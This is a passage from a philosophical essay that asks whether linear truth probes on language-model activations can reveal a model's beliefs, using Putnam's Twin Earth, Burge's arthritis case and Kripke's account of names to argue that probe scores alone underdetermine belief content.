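# Content Externalism and Probing Language Models for Beliefs

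## Probes, representations and beliefs

Probing is a technique from interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A researcher records the numbers that a language model computes while processing a sentence, then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the sentence from those numbers alone. The property may be grammatical, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, or it may be whether the sentence is true. Several groups have trained probes that separate true statements from false ones, and some have described this as access to what the model believes. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), Azaria and Mitchell wrote of extracting a model's "internal belief" when they published an early truth probe in 2023, and titled their paper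 "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Much of this work aims at lie detection, since a probe might reveal when a model's output conflicts with what the model believes.

Content externalism is the view in the philosophy of mind and language that what a thought is about depends partly on facts outside the thinker, such as the thinker's surroundings, linguistic community or history. Whether this is a problem for probes depends on what a probe does and on how much people claim based on its results.

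### From a sentence to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that carries information about that token and none about its neighbours. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens into the lists of later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" comes to reflect the "New" before it. A small neural network then transforms each list separately.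 The model computes its prediction from the last layer's list for the last token, so any information that affects the prediction must have reached that list by then.

An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the model computes for a given token at a given layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. The full stop at the end of a sentence therefore has 32 activations, or 131,072 numbers in total. The model computes new activations for each text, but what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards.

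Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, it learns further from instructions, human ratings or checked answers. Pre-training does not directly reward keeping track of what is true, but Herrmann and Levinstein think there is a serious possibility that models do so anyway because it helps them predict text. They point out that evolution did not directly reward tracking the truth either, yet humans sometimes do it.

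### Training a linear probe

To train a truth probe, researchers need statements whose truth is settled. Poulis and colleagues drew on existing sets of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France.", some true and some false, each with a label: 1 for true, 0 for false. They ran every sentence through the model and recorded the activation at the closing full stop, since attention runs only from earlier tokens to later ones and the final position is where information from the whole sentence can collect. From each activation they subtracted the average over the training set, a step called mean-centring. Then they fitted a linear probe, which has this form:

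score = sigmoid(w · h)

Here h is the mean-centred activation and w is a list of numbers of the same length. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps that sum to a number between 0 and 1, with zero mapped to 0.5. Training adjusts w so that true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The researchers then test the probe on statements not used in training.

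Suppose an activation had only three numbers, the training average was (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), and training had produced w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3). The model processes "The city of Paris is in France." and the activation at the full stop is (3.0, −0.5, 2.0). Subtracting the average gives h = (1.0, −1.0, 1.0). Then w · h = 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.6, and sigmoid(1.6) is about 0.83, so the probe classifies the statement as true. If "The city of Paris is in Australia." yields the activation (1.0, 1.0, 1.5), then h = (−1.0, 0.5, 0.5), w · h = −0.8 − 0.25 + 0.15 = −0.9, and the score is about 0.29.

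Geometrically, each activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the activation. The vector w is an arrow in that space, and the score depends only on how far the point lies along the arrow. Poulis and colleagues define w as the "truth direction" at the given layer, so any vector the fitting produced would have had that name.

The probe never receives the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person who is considering a claim believes it. The comparison leaves out that the labels record whether a sentence is true, not whether the model takes it to be true. If a model were firmly mistaken about the location of some city, training would still push w towards the correct answer for that city, and a probe whose output matched the model's mistaken belief would be penalized.

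### Vehicle, content and attitude

Philosophers who write about representation distinguish between vehicle, content and attitude. Suppose, to use an example from Williams and colleagues, that a model has processed the sentence "The house is on fire." The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, which might be the whole activation at the full stop in some middle layer, or only that activation's position along one direction. The content is what the vehicle represents, here that the house is on fire, and it gives the condition under which the representation is accurate. The attitude is how the system holds that content. A person can believe that the house is on fire, suppose it for the sake of a story, or intend to bring it about. The content is the same in each case, but the attitude affects what the person does, such as whether they call the fire brigade.

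The interpretability literature often blurs the distinction between vehicle and content. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* introduces this distinction to interpretability researchers and collects passages in which the same authors use "feature" both for a part of the network and for something in the image, such as a dog's head. The term "truth direction" can cause similar confusion because it names a vehicle after the content researchers hope it has.

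### Four claims about a successful probe

Suppose that a probe does well on statements it has not met before. Four conclusions are then on offer, and discussions of probing often run them together:

1. The model's activations carry information that correlates with truth.
2. Some state of the model represents something.
3. What that state represents is that a certain statement is true.
4. The model believes the statement.

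Probe accuracy directly supports the claim about information. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) sets out the exact sense of "information" used here. The mutual information of two variables is I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains given Y. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke reduces uncertainty about whether something is burning. If half of the test statements are true, the initial uncertainty about a label is one bit. A probe that classifies 90 per cent of them correctly, and is wrong equally often on true and false statements, reduces that uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. Its outputs therefore carry about 0.53 bits of information about truth, and the activations must carry at least as much. This information usually does not come from the choice of words, since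 *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that wording alone predicts the labels at close to chance on most of the truth datasets it examines.

An internal state can carry information about a feature without representing it. In Yetman's example, a printed map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory. It represents the streets and not the ink, because the person holding it uses the information about the streets to find their way and does nothing with the information about the ink. Yetman proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions. The state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables behaviour that deals with the feature robustly, even when circumstances change a little; and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. A probe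 on its own tests only the first condition.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the moves from the model's activations, then work out the colour of every square using rules the probe learned in its own training. It would be accurate even if nothing in the model represented the board. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can do much less of the computation itself, but it too can pick up information that the model never uses.

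A state that represents something might not represent truth. Researchers have to train probes on plain, settled facts, and many other properties coincide with truth in such training data. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the properties of being true and easy to verify online, and of being true and believed by most Westerners. They want to find a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag, with whatever else it has computed, to determine its output. Even such a tag leaves a question about content, because representing that the sentence "Paris is in France" is true means representing something about a sentence, and a model could in principle represent that Paris is in France without representing any sentence.

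Belief brings in the attitude. A model that is writing a novel, or following out a supposition, may need to keep track of what is true in the story, and a state that does this job is not yet a belief about the world. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the state is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to be right.
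- Coherence: the verdicts fit together across negation, conjunction and paraphrase.
- Uniformity: one method of decoding works for cities, numbers and other subjects alike.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way appropriate to belief, when it produces its output.

Goldstein and Levinstein do not think representation is enough for belief either. They argue that nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that language models have robust ones suggestive but inconclusive. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) likewise bases the attribution of beliefs on a formal account of how holding a belief would affect a model's decisions. In its tests on screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments, the probabilities that models stated in words were fairly good measurements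 of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models, so probes are not the only way to measure a model's beliefs.

### What fixes content: information and use

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) broadens the search for beliefs inside models. He calls for explaining AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, desiring or supposing that it is hot outside. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" can both be active whether the system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move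 itself.

Chalmers also separates standing beliefs, which a network would encode in its weights, from judgments active at a given moment, which it would encode in its activations. A truth probe could at most find the active judgments. To avoid a dispute about whether machines have minds, he works with "generalized" attitudes, a category broad enough to include those of a thermostat, which represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he similarly speaks of "quasi-beliefs".

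A thought log requires a theory of what gives a state its content, and Chalmers finds two ideas in most such theories. The first is information, the idea that what a state represents depends on what causes it. For example, a cell in the visual system represents edges of a certain orientation because it fires when such edges are present. The second is use, the idea that what a state represents depends on its effects on later processing and behaviour.

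Probing tests for information by looking for correlations between activations and facts. Intervention tests for use by changing an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. For instance, after "I ate these", a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If a researcher edits the activation for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes the more likely word, that is evidence that the model was using the information about number.

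Few philosophers think either idea is enough on its own. Information seems to work well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, while use works better for these but often does not determine which of several contents a state has. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that naturalistic theories have converged on requiring both, and add that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong. A probe's accuracy does not show that the state it decodes has its own standard of correctness, because accuracy is measured against labels that the researchers supply.

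If content depends on what causes a state, some of the relevant facts may lie outside the model, in cities and fires or in the history of the words for them. Chalmers therefore lets an interpreter use facts about a system's environment, and he counts externalism among the challenges for the project. In a truth probe, such facts enter when researchers label the training statements, but once w is fixed, the score depends only on the activation.

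A probe reads only the inside of the model. Can it find a state whose content depends on the outside?

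## Why externalists say content depends on the world outside the thinker

Externalists argue mostly from thought experiments. Typically, a philosopher describes two people who are alike on the inside but whose surroundings differ in some way, and asks whether they mean or believe the same things. The best-known cases date from the 1970s. The earlier ones concern the meanings of words, and later ones extend the conclusion to beliefs.

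### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, set out to refute a pair of assumptions that he found throughout earlier theories of meaning. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of (the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits). Putnam used "psychological state" in a narrow sense, for states that don't require anything to exist besides the person in them. Being jealous of a rival is not a narrow state, because it requires a rival to exist. Together the assumptions imply that if two speakers are in the same narrow state, their words have the same extension. Putnam described a case in which this seems false.

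Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth, where people speak what sounds like English. The liquid in its lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is a different chemical compound, which Putnam calls XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, when nobody on either planet knows the relevant chemistry. His counterpart on Twin Earth has the same feelings, sensations and inner monologue. Putnam argues that, even so, Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and his counterpart's applies to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that they had found water on Twin Earth, but would correct themselves after analysing the liquid.

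Putnam argues that "water" did not apply to XYZ even in 1750, so its meaning did not change when chemistry advanced. His argument draws on how people explain such words. A speaker points to a glass and says "this is water", on the understanding that other things are water if they are the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their underlying nature, and people can be wrong about that for centuries. An English speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken. Similarly, Putnam claims that Archimedes would have been wrong to call a piece of metal gold if it passed every test he had but differed from gold in its hidden structure.

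The local samples might have had more than one hidden structure. The word "jade", for example, applies to two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Putnam accepts that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. The extension of Oscar's word therefore depends on what is in the lakes near him, and he could not discover this by reflecting on his own thoughts.

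*Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* lists some of the assumptions behind the case: the two liquids must be distinct natural kinds, the word must be meant to express a natural-kind concept, and the twins must have no opinions about chemistry. The twins cannot be exact physical duplicates, since human bodies contain a great deal of water, but Putnam needs them to match only in their narrow psychological states. Tyler Burge points out in *Other Bodies* (1982) that using a substance people do not ingest, such as aluminium, would avoid the problem.

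More recently, Miller, in *'Water' and 'Water'*, doubts that Putnam can show that the twins use the same word. Miller argues that if they know two different words that merely resemble each other, they are not psychologically alike. An externalist could reply that if only outside facts make the words different, then knowing one word and not the other is not a narrow state, so the twins can still be alike internally.

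Ordinary speakers are less decided about Twin Earth than philosophers used to assume. In experiments, they tend to agree both that the liquid there is water in a sense and that ultimately it is not water. Putnam's argument can still work, because it requires only one sense of "water" that depends on hidden structure.

### Elms, beeches and experts

Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet he referred to elms when he said "elm" and to beeches when he said "beech". Suppose that the two words are switched on Twin Earth, where a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Putnam lives. When the duplicate says "elm", he means beech. Since nothing inside the two men differs, Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

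The trees can be the same on both planets in this example, but other people use the words differently. Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people talk about gold because they wear it, sell it or worry about its price, but only a few can tell whether a piece of metal really is gold. The others rely on those few. The community's collective way of recognizing gold fixes what the word applies to when any member uses it. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, whereas earlier philosophers had thought of words as tools like a hammer, which one person can use alone. He conjectured that every linguistic community has some words like this, although not all words are ("chair" is not).

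Speakers still need some knowledge of their own to acquire a word, and Putnam held that their community sets the minimum standard for each one. Someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger", whatever the experts know. English speakers have to know roughly what tigers look like and be able to tell them from leopards, but they don't have to be able to tell elms from beeches.

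### Names and how people pass them on

Other people also matter to the reference of names. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued against the theory that a name refers to whoever best fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the description theory, these people would then be talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke finds it obvious that they would be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. Similarly, many real people know of the mathematician Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms. Kripke had heard that Dedekind discovered them first, but "Peano" does not refer to Dedekind.

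Descriptions can also be too vague to identify one person. A person who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" can still use the name to refer to Feynman.

Kripke replaces descriptions with a two-stage account. First, in an "initial baptism", someone names a thing by pointing to it or describing it. The astronomer Leverrier, for instance, may have introduced "Neptune" for whichever planet was disturbing the orbits of certain others, before anyone had seen it. Other people then learn the name and pass it on, in a chain that leads back to the thing named. Each person who learns the name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, a causal path still connects the aardvark's name to the emperor, but the name now refers to the aardvark because the owner did not intend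 to keep the earlier reference.

A name's reference depends on the actual chain of communication by which the name reached the speaker, even if the speaker has forgotten that chain or remembers it wrongly. Kripke imagines a man who learned the name "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator. The man later comes to think he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy, but he still refers to the orator when he says "Cicero".

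Kripke said he was giving a better picture of reference, not a complete theory. Some chains do not preserve reference. One runs from the name "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him. The account also takes for granted the notion of intending to use a name with the same reference, so it describes how reference passes from one speaker to another without reducing reference to anything more basic.

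### From words to beliefs

Putnam's argument was about words. He even allowed that Oscar and his counterpart might have exactly the same thoughts. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended externalism to thoughts themselves, using a case with three steps:

1. A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, for instance that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. He comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor replies that this cannot be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
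2. Now imagine that the man had lived in a different community. Up to the moment when he reports his fear, his body, his sensations and the words he hears and speaks are all exactly the same. In this community, however, doctors, dictionaries and informed laypeople use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In the imagined community "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. It is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. He therefore does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis. He has other beliefs, which he would express in the same words.

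The man's statement to his doctor is false in the actual community but true in the imagined one. Considered in isolation, the man is the same in both situations, so Burge concludes that his beliefs differ because of his social environment.

Burge claims that the content itself differs in the arthritis case, and he distinguishes this from a more modest kind of dependence on the outside world. In *Other Bodies* he describes Alfred, who looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If someone had swapped in an identical-looking apple with a rotten core, Alfred's belief would have been false. But he would have thought about the apple in the same way, so the same content is just applied to a different object.

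He makes the same claim about Twin Earth. Suppose that Adam, on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth both hear someone say "Water lacks oxygen" and believe it. Adam's belief is false, but his counterpart's is true if XYZ contains no oxygen, although neither has a particular sample in mind. The counterpart has never come across water or met anyone who has, so he has lacked the usual means of acquiring the concept. And if his beliefs were about water, many of his everyday ones would be false, such as the belief that there is water in a nearby stream, even though he formed them just as Adam formed his true ones.

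The arthritis case does not depend on natural kinds. A similar story works for any concept that a person can have while understanding it incompletely. Another of Burge's cases, from 1986, does not require incomplete understanding. *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* (Sawyer, 2003) describes it as follows. A man who uses the word "sofa" correctly begins to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious objects, and that people are wrong to think of them as furniture. He proposes sensible tests of this theory. In the alternative situation, his history is the same, but the objects that look like sofas really are works of art or religious objects, most would collapse if anyone sat on them, and there are no sofas. The man has false beliefs about sofas in the first situation and true beliefs about something else in the second.

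Burge held that this argument applies to any substantive notion of physical objects, events, stuffs or properties, since people can form unorthodox theories about almost anything. But in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey argues that Burge's examples do not show that all general terms have meanings that depend on the environment.

### Surroundings, usage and history

In these cases, content depends on physical surroundings, on how a community uses its words, or on history. In Putnam's version of Twin Earth, the liquids differ, and in 1750 neither planet has experts who could tell them apart. In the arthritis case, the man's ailments are the same and only other people's usage differs. What a name refers to can depend on history alone. Two people might live in the same town today and hear the same conversations, yet use "Cicero" for different men because they first learned the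 name from different people.

A thinker's surroundings, language community and history usually work together to determine content. Suppose that Adam travels to Twin Earth, points to a stream of XYZ and says "Water flows in that stream". Burge thinks this is false, because Adam is still speaking English and his word "water" still applies to the liquid on the planet where he learned it. A change of surroundings therefore need not change content immediately. Teleosemantics, which ties content to biological or learned functions, appeals to a different kind of history, the selection or learning that gave a state its function.

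### What internalists say about the cases

An internalist can accept that the twins are talking about different liquids and still insist that they think the same thing. On this view, Oscar thinks of water as something like "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes around here." His counterpart thinks of XYZ under the same description, but his "around here" refers to a different place. Similarly, two people who each think "I have a headache" think of themselves in the same way, although each is thinking about a different person. Putnam himself encouraged this reading by comparing "water" to indexicals, words such as "I" and "here" whose reference varies with context.

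Burge thinks the comparison was a mistake, and Adam's trip to Twin Earth shows why. If "water" meant "the liquid we call 'water' around here", Adam would be right to call the stream water, because "here" would now refer to Twin Earth. But Putnam and Burge agree that Twin Earth has no water.

An internalist might try to repair the description by tying it to the place where the speaker learned the word. The twins would then share a description, but it would fit H2O for one and XYZ for the other, so the shared description would not determine when their thoughts are true. Some internalists accept this but argue that psychology should still study what the twins share, which they call narrow content. Philosophers still debate the case. In *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, Dierig (2025) rejects Burge's argument from Twin Earth to externalism about the mind but thinks a different argument from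 the same case succeeds.

An internalist can say that the patient's mistake in the arthritis case is about a word. Iacona (1999), in *Mental arthritis*, considers a reformulation of this kind. Perhaps the man believes that he has a disease called "arthritis" in his thigh. He would then believe the same thing in both communities, and the belief would be false in one and true in the other because the communities use the word differently. This explains the doctor's appeal to a definition well, but it fits the man's other beliefs less well. When he thinks that arthritis is better than cancer of the liver, he seems to be comparing two diseases, and the comparison has little to do with the word "arthritis". He could also have a belief about the word and a belief about the disease at the same time, so showing that he has the first would not show that he lacks the second.

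Alternatively, the patient might have his own concept, which covers the ailment in his thigh as well as arthritis, in which case what he told the doctor was true. But then the doctor did not contradict him, and it is hard to explain why he changed his mind. Most people use some words a little differently from those around them. If each difference produced a private concept, people would share far fewer beliefs than they appear to, and psychological generalizations about them would be harder to state. Sawyer regards this as a serious drawback.

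To avoid the externalist conclusion, the philosopher Åsa Wikforss suggests that the man can have the ordinary concept of arthritis in both situations, because the two communities may just have different theories of the same disease. Doctors in our community might one day discover that arthritis can affect ligaments. Sawyer replies that Wikforss confuses what the people in the story could know with what is true in it, since Burge stipulates that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. She adds that the proposal does not work against the sofa case, where the man fully understands the word.

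None of this proves externalism. Sawyer acknowledges that some interpretations of Burge's cases are consistent with internalism, but argues that their disadvantages are too great. More recently, the New Statesman (2025) quoted her as saying "We're all externalists now", which is an exaggeration, since philosophers such as Wikforss have defended internalism.

### What follows if the arguments work

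If the arguments work, two thinkers can be exactly alike on the inside and still differ in the contents of their thoughts. Philosophers often express this using the notion of supervenience. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* gives the usual definition: A-states supervene on B-states if there can be no difference in A-states without a difference in B-states. Externalists deny that contents supervene on the internal states of the individual. One can also write the claim as

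C = f(I, E)

where C is the content of a thought, I is the thinker's internal state and E stands for the relevant facts about surroundings, usage and history. The thought experiments keep I the same and change E, and C changes as a result.

Externalists conclude that content can depend on the environment, not that every concept depends on it in every way. For example, it is hard to think of a Twin Earth where different physical surroundings would give "zero" a different meaning. Thinkers also don't have to know the outside facts that help fix the contents of their thoughts, so Oscar can think about water without having heard of hydrogen.

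Externalism also does not imply that thoughts are located outside the head. A banknote is genuine because of where it was printed, but it can still be in someone's wallet. The review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Putnam's slogan on similar grounds, arguing that meanings are in the head but that facts about the outside world help determine which meanings they are.

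Internal states still matter to content under externalism. Burge's patient can have beliefs about arthritis partly because he already knows a good deal about it, and someone who took snowballs for tigers would not have acquired the word "tiger". In Kripke's account, each speaker has to intend to keep a word's earlier reference. If content depends only on a thinker's internal state and the relevant facts about their surroundings, community and history, then any difference in content that arises while those facts stay the same must come from a difference in internal state. Suppose Oscar believes that the glass in front of him contains water, and a minute later believes that it contains gin. If the external facts have not changed, his internal state must have changed.

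## The argument from externalism against reading beliefs off activations

A truth probe computes its score only from a model's internal state. If externalism is right, two models could be internally identical and still have different beliefs, and a probe would give both the same score. On a moderate version of the argument, a probe's score is therefore incomplete evidence of what a model believes. On a strong version, a model trained only on text has no beliefs about the world for a probe to find.

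### The moderate argument

The moderate argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The content of many beliefs depends partly on facts outside the believer.
2. Once researchers have trained a probe, its score depends only on the activation.
3. To identify a belief, one has to identify its content.
4. Therefore, a probe's score alone does not identify any of these beliefs.

Suppose a rule r turned a probe's score s into the content of the model's belief. In the notation C = f(I, E), externalists think that the same I can produce different contents in two environments, E1 and E2. The activation is part of I, so s is the same in both environments, and so is r(s). But the contents differ, so r gets at least one of them wrong. A more powerful probe would not help, because even a rule that used every activation and weight in the model would still depend only on I.

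Some probing methods produce more than a score. Chalmers describes one that Feng and colleagues published in 2024, in which one probe finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third matches the names to the countries. The output might be LivesIn(Greg, Italy), which looks much more like the content of a belief than a number does. But the method still computes this output from activations. Suppose two people who know different men called Greg each tell the same model, in the same words, that Greg lives in Italy. The activations and the output will be the same in both cases, even though the sentences are about different men. This is a realistic twin case, but a weak one, because the argument requires a difference in content, and Burge could treat this case like Alfred's apple, as a single content applied to two objects.

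The argument also covers only some beliefs. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers calls an expression "Twin-Earthable" if someone could use it without deferring to other speakers and have a twin whose corresponding use has a different extension. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero" is not. However, a person who defers, meaning by "zero" whatever the experts mean by it, might mean something else in a different community. It is unclear whether a language model defers in this way. It learned all its words from other people's text, which resembles deference, but if it can do arithmetic with "zero", it seems to have some mastery of its own. If so, the argument applies more clearly to probes for statements about water or diseases than to those for statements about sums.

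To identify a belief, a probe also has to distinguish it from other attitudes. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer, for example, might accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief by varying the circumstances. What people accept changes with the practical stakes, while what they believe responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to draw this distinction. They may well be right, but internalists face the same difficulty, so it doesn't strengthen the argument from externalism.

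### Two models and two liquids

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) replaces the people in Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment with physically identical twins that think and use language but have no senses apart from a channel for text. Chalmers holds that when they process the word "water", the twin on Earth refers to H2O and the twin on Twin Earth refers to XYZ. He doesn't claim that language models are thinkers of this kind, but he sees no obvious reason why what a model refers to couldn't depend on its environment in the same way, if models can refer at all.

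To apply this to probes, suppose that in 1750 engineers on both planets have computers that can train a language model. Nobody on either planet knows the relevant chemistry, and the writers of the two planets have produced exactly the same text. The engineers start from the same random weights and present the text in the same order. Training is then the same calculation on both planets, so the two models end up with the same weights.

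Each team then trains a truth probe on everyday statements that have the same labels on both planets. The two probes are identical because the activations and labels match. Suppose again that an activation has only three numbers, the training average is (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3). When either model processes "Water fills the oceans", its activation at the full stop is (4.2, −0.6, 1.9). Subtracting the average gives h = (2.2, −1.1, 0.9), so w · h = 1.76 + 0.55 + 0.27 = 2.58, and both probes output sigmoid(2.58), which is about 0.93.

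On the externalist view, if these models have beliefs about the liquid at all, the Earth model's belief is true only if H2O fills Earth's oceans, and the Twin Earth model's belief is true only if XYZ fills Twin Earth's. If someone replaced all the H2O on Earth with XYZ overnight, the Earth model's belief would become false, but its score would still be 0.93. Talking to the models would not reveal the difference between their beliefs either, because they assign the same probabilities to every possible next token.

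A third model could have the same weights as the other two by accident if, on a planet with no writing, a faulty machine filled a computer's memory with random numbers that happened to match them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) asks whether a system with the right internal organization but the wrong history can have genuine representational content, and presents this as a challenge for theories that base content on evolution. A strict theory of this kind implies that the accidental model represents nothing. Yet the model would also score 0.93 for "Water fills the oceans" and would discuss the oceans just as fluently. The score is therefore compatible with a belief about H2O, a belief about XYZ and no belief at all.

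None of this is new evidence for externalism. An internalist who thinks Oscar and his counterpart share a thought will say the same about the two models, and may find it absurd to treat the accidental model differently. Externalism is also easier to accept for humans in one respect, since nobody doubts that Oscar is thinking about something.

### When the text differs too

Burge's arthritis case works differently for language models. Suppose one model is trained on our community's text and another on the text of Burge's imagined community, where "arthritis" also covers the ailment in the patient's thigh. That community's dictionaries define the word differently, its textbooks describe other symptoms, and its doctors write about arthritis of the thigh. After "He has arthritis in his", the second model will probably give "thigh" a higher probability than the first, which requires different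 weights. A probe might score "People can get arthritis in the thigh" at 0.08 in the first model and 0.91 in the second.

Language models trained in Burge's two communities would differ internally. Burge's patient could plausibly hear and speak the same words in both communities because he has never looked up "arthritis", but the models would have processed the communities' dictionaries, which define the word differently. Much of a model's social environment is its input, so the usage that is outside the patient's head leaves traces in the model's weights.

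Models trained on text from Earth and Twin Earth would similarly differ once chemists on the two planets had analyzed their liquids. The two models of 1750 match because no writer on either planet could tell the liquids apart, but later text from Earth would describe "water" as H2O, and later text from Twin Earth would describe it as XYZ. An externalist could respond by imagining a planet where "hydrogen" and "oxygen" also refer to other substances, so that even the chemistry books match word for word. But then every experiment in those books would have to come out the same with different substances, which makes the story increasingly hard to believe. Exact twins among models trained on modern text would therefore be much rarer than the thought experiments might suggest.

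The arthritis case still supports the moderate argument, because a difference between two scores is not enough to tell us how the beliefs differ. The second model scored 0.91 because its community uses the word more widely, so its belief about the thigh would be true. A model trained on our own community's text could also score 0.91, if enough people had made the patient's mistake in writing. On Burge's view, that model would have a false belief about arthritis. Someone who knew only the score could not tell these cases apart. Scores for other sentences, such as the textbook definition, would help, but the most direct way to find out is to look at the text and the community that wrote it.

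Engineers could also recreate Burge's case on purpose by deleting every passage in which the two communities use "arthritis" differently. If the remaining text was identical, the models trained on it would be identical too, and only the people who wrote the text would differ. Whether the models would then have different beliefs depends on whether a model can defer to a community. Burge's patient does this when he accepts the doctor's correction. It is less clear what would count as deference in a model that has finished training and is never corrected.

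### Labels from the world

A defender of probing might reply that probes already depend on outside facts, because their labels come from the world. A probe's accuracy is how often it agrees with those labels, so accuracy is a relation between the model and the world, even though an individual score is not.

The twin models show that this is correct. Suppose that chemists later test both probes on the same 100 statements. Five of these are like "Water contains hydrogen", which is true on Earth but false on Twin Earth, assuming that XYZ contains no hydrogen. The probes score four of the five above 0.5 by luck, since no text from 1750 contains the word "hydrogen". The other 95 statements have the same labels on both planets, and the probes get 86 of them right. Accuracy is then (86 + 4)/100 = 90 per cent on Earth but (86 + 1)/100 = 87 per cent on Twin Earth, even though both probes give the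 same 100 scores.

Accuracy therefore contains information about the world that no score does, but not enough to identify what a model believes. A label records whether a statement is true but not what would make it true. "Water fills the oceans" is labeled 1 on both planets, although H2O makes it true on one and XYZ on the other.

Researchers also have to interpret a sentence before they can label it. A chemist from Earth who labels "Water contains hydrogen" as true has taken "water" to mean H2O. If she used her labels to test the model on Twin Earth, she would measure 90 per cent accuracy, while local chemists measure 87 per cent. Yet on the externalist view, the local chemists, not she, have understood the model correctly, so higher accuracy does not guarantee a better interpretation.

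Accuracy does reveal some other bad choices of labels. Friedman and Duede mention work on the model that learned Othello, where classifying squares as black or white gave very different results from classifying them by whose turn it was. They worry that researchers will project concepts that are easy for people to identify onto a model that uses others. But researchers can notice when one set of labels works much better than another and switch, whereas the chemist from Earth would see no such difference on Twin Earth.

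Labels are easiest to interpret when a text describes an invented situation. Chalmers describes a 2021 experiment by Belinda Li and colleagues, who gave a network sentences such as "The key is in the chest" and trained probes to detect whether propositions such as contains(chest, key) were true. There is no key outside the story, so the text determines both what the sentence is about and whether it is true. Externalism therefore matters much less here than it does for claims about real cities, substances and diseases, where, as Chalmers points out, researchers also find it much harder to establish the truths they need for their labels.

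### Adding the environment to the evidence

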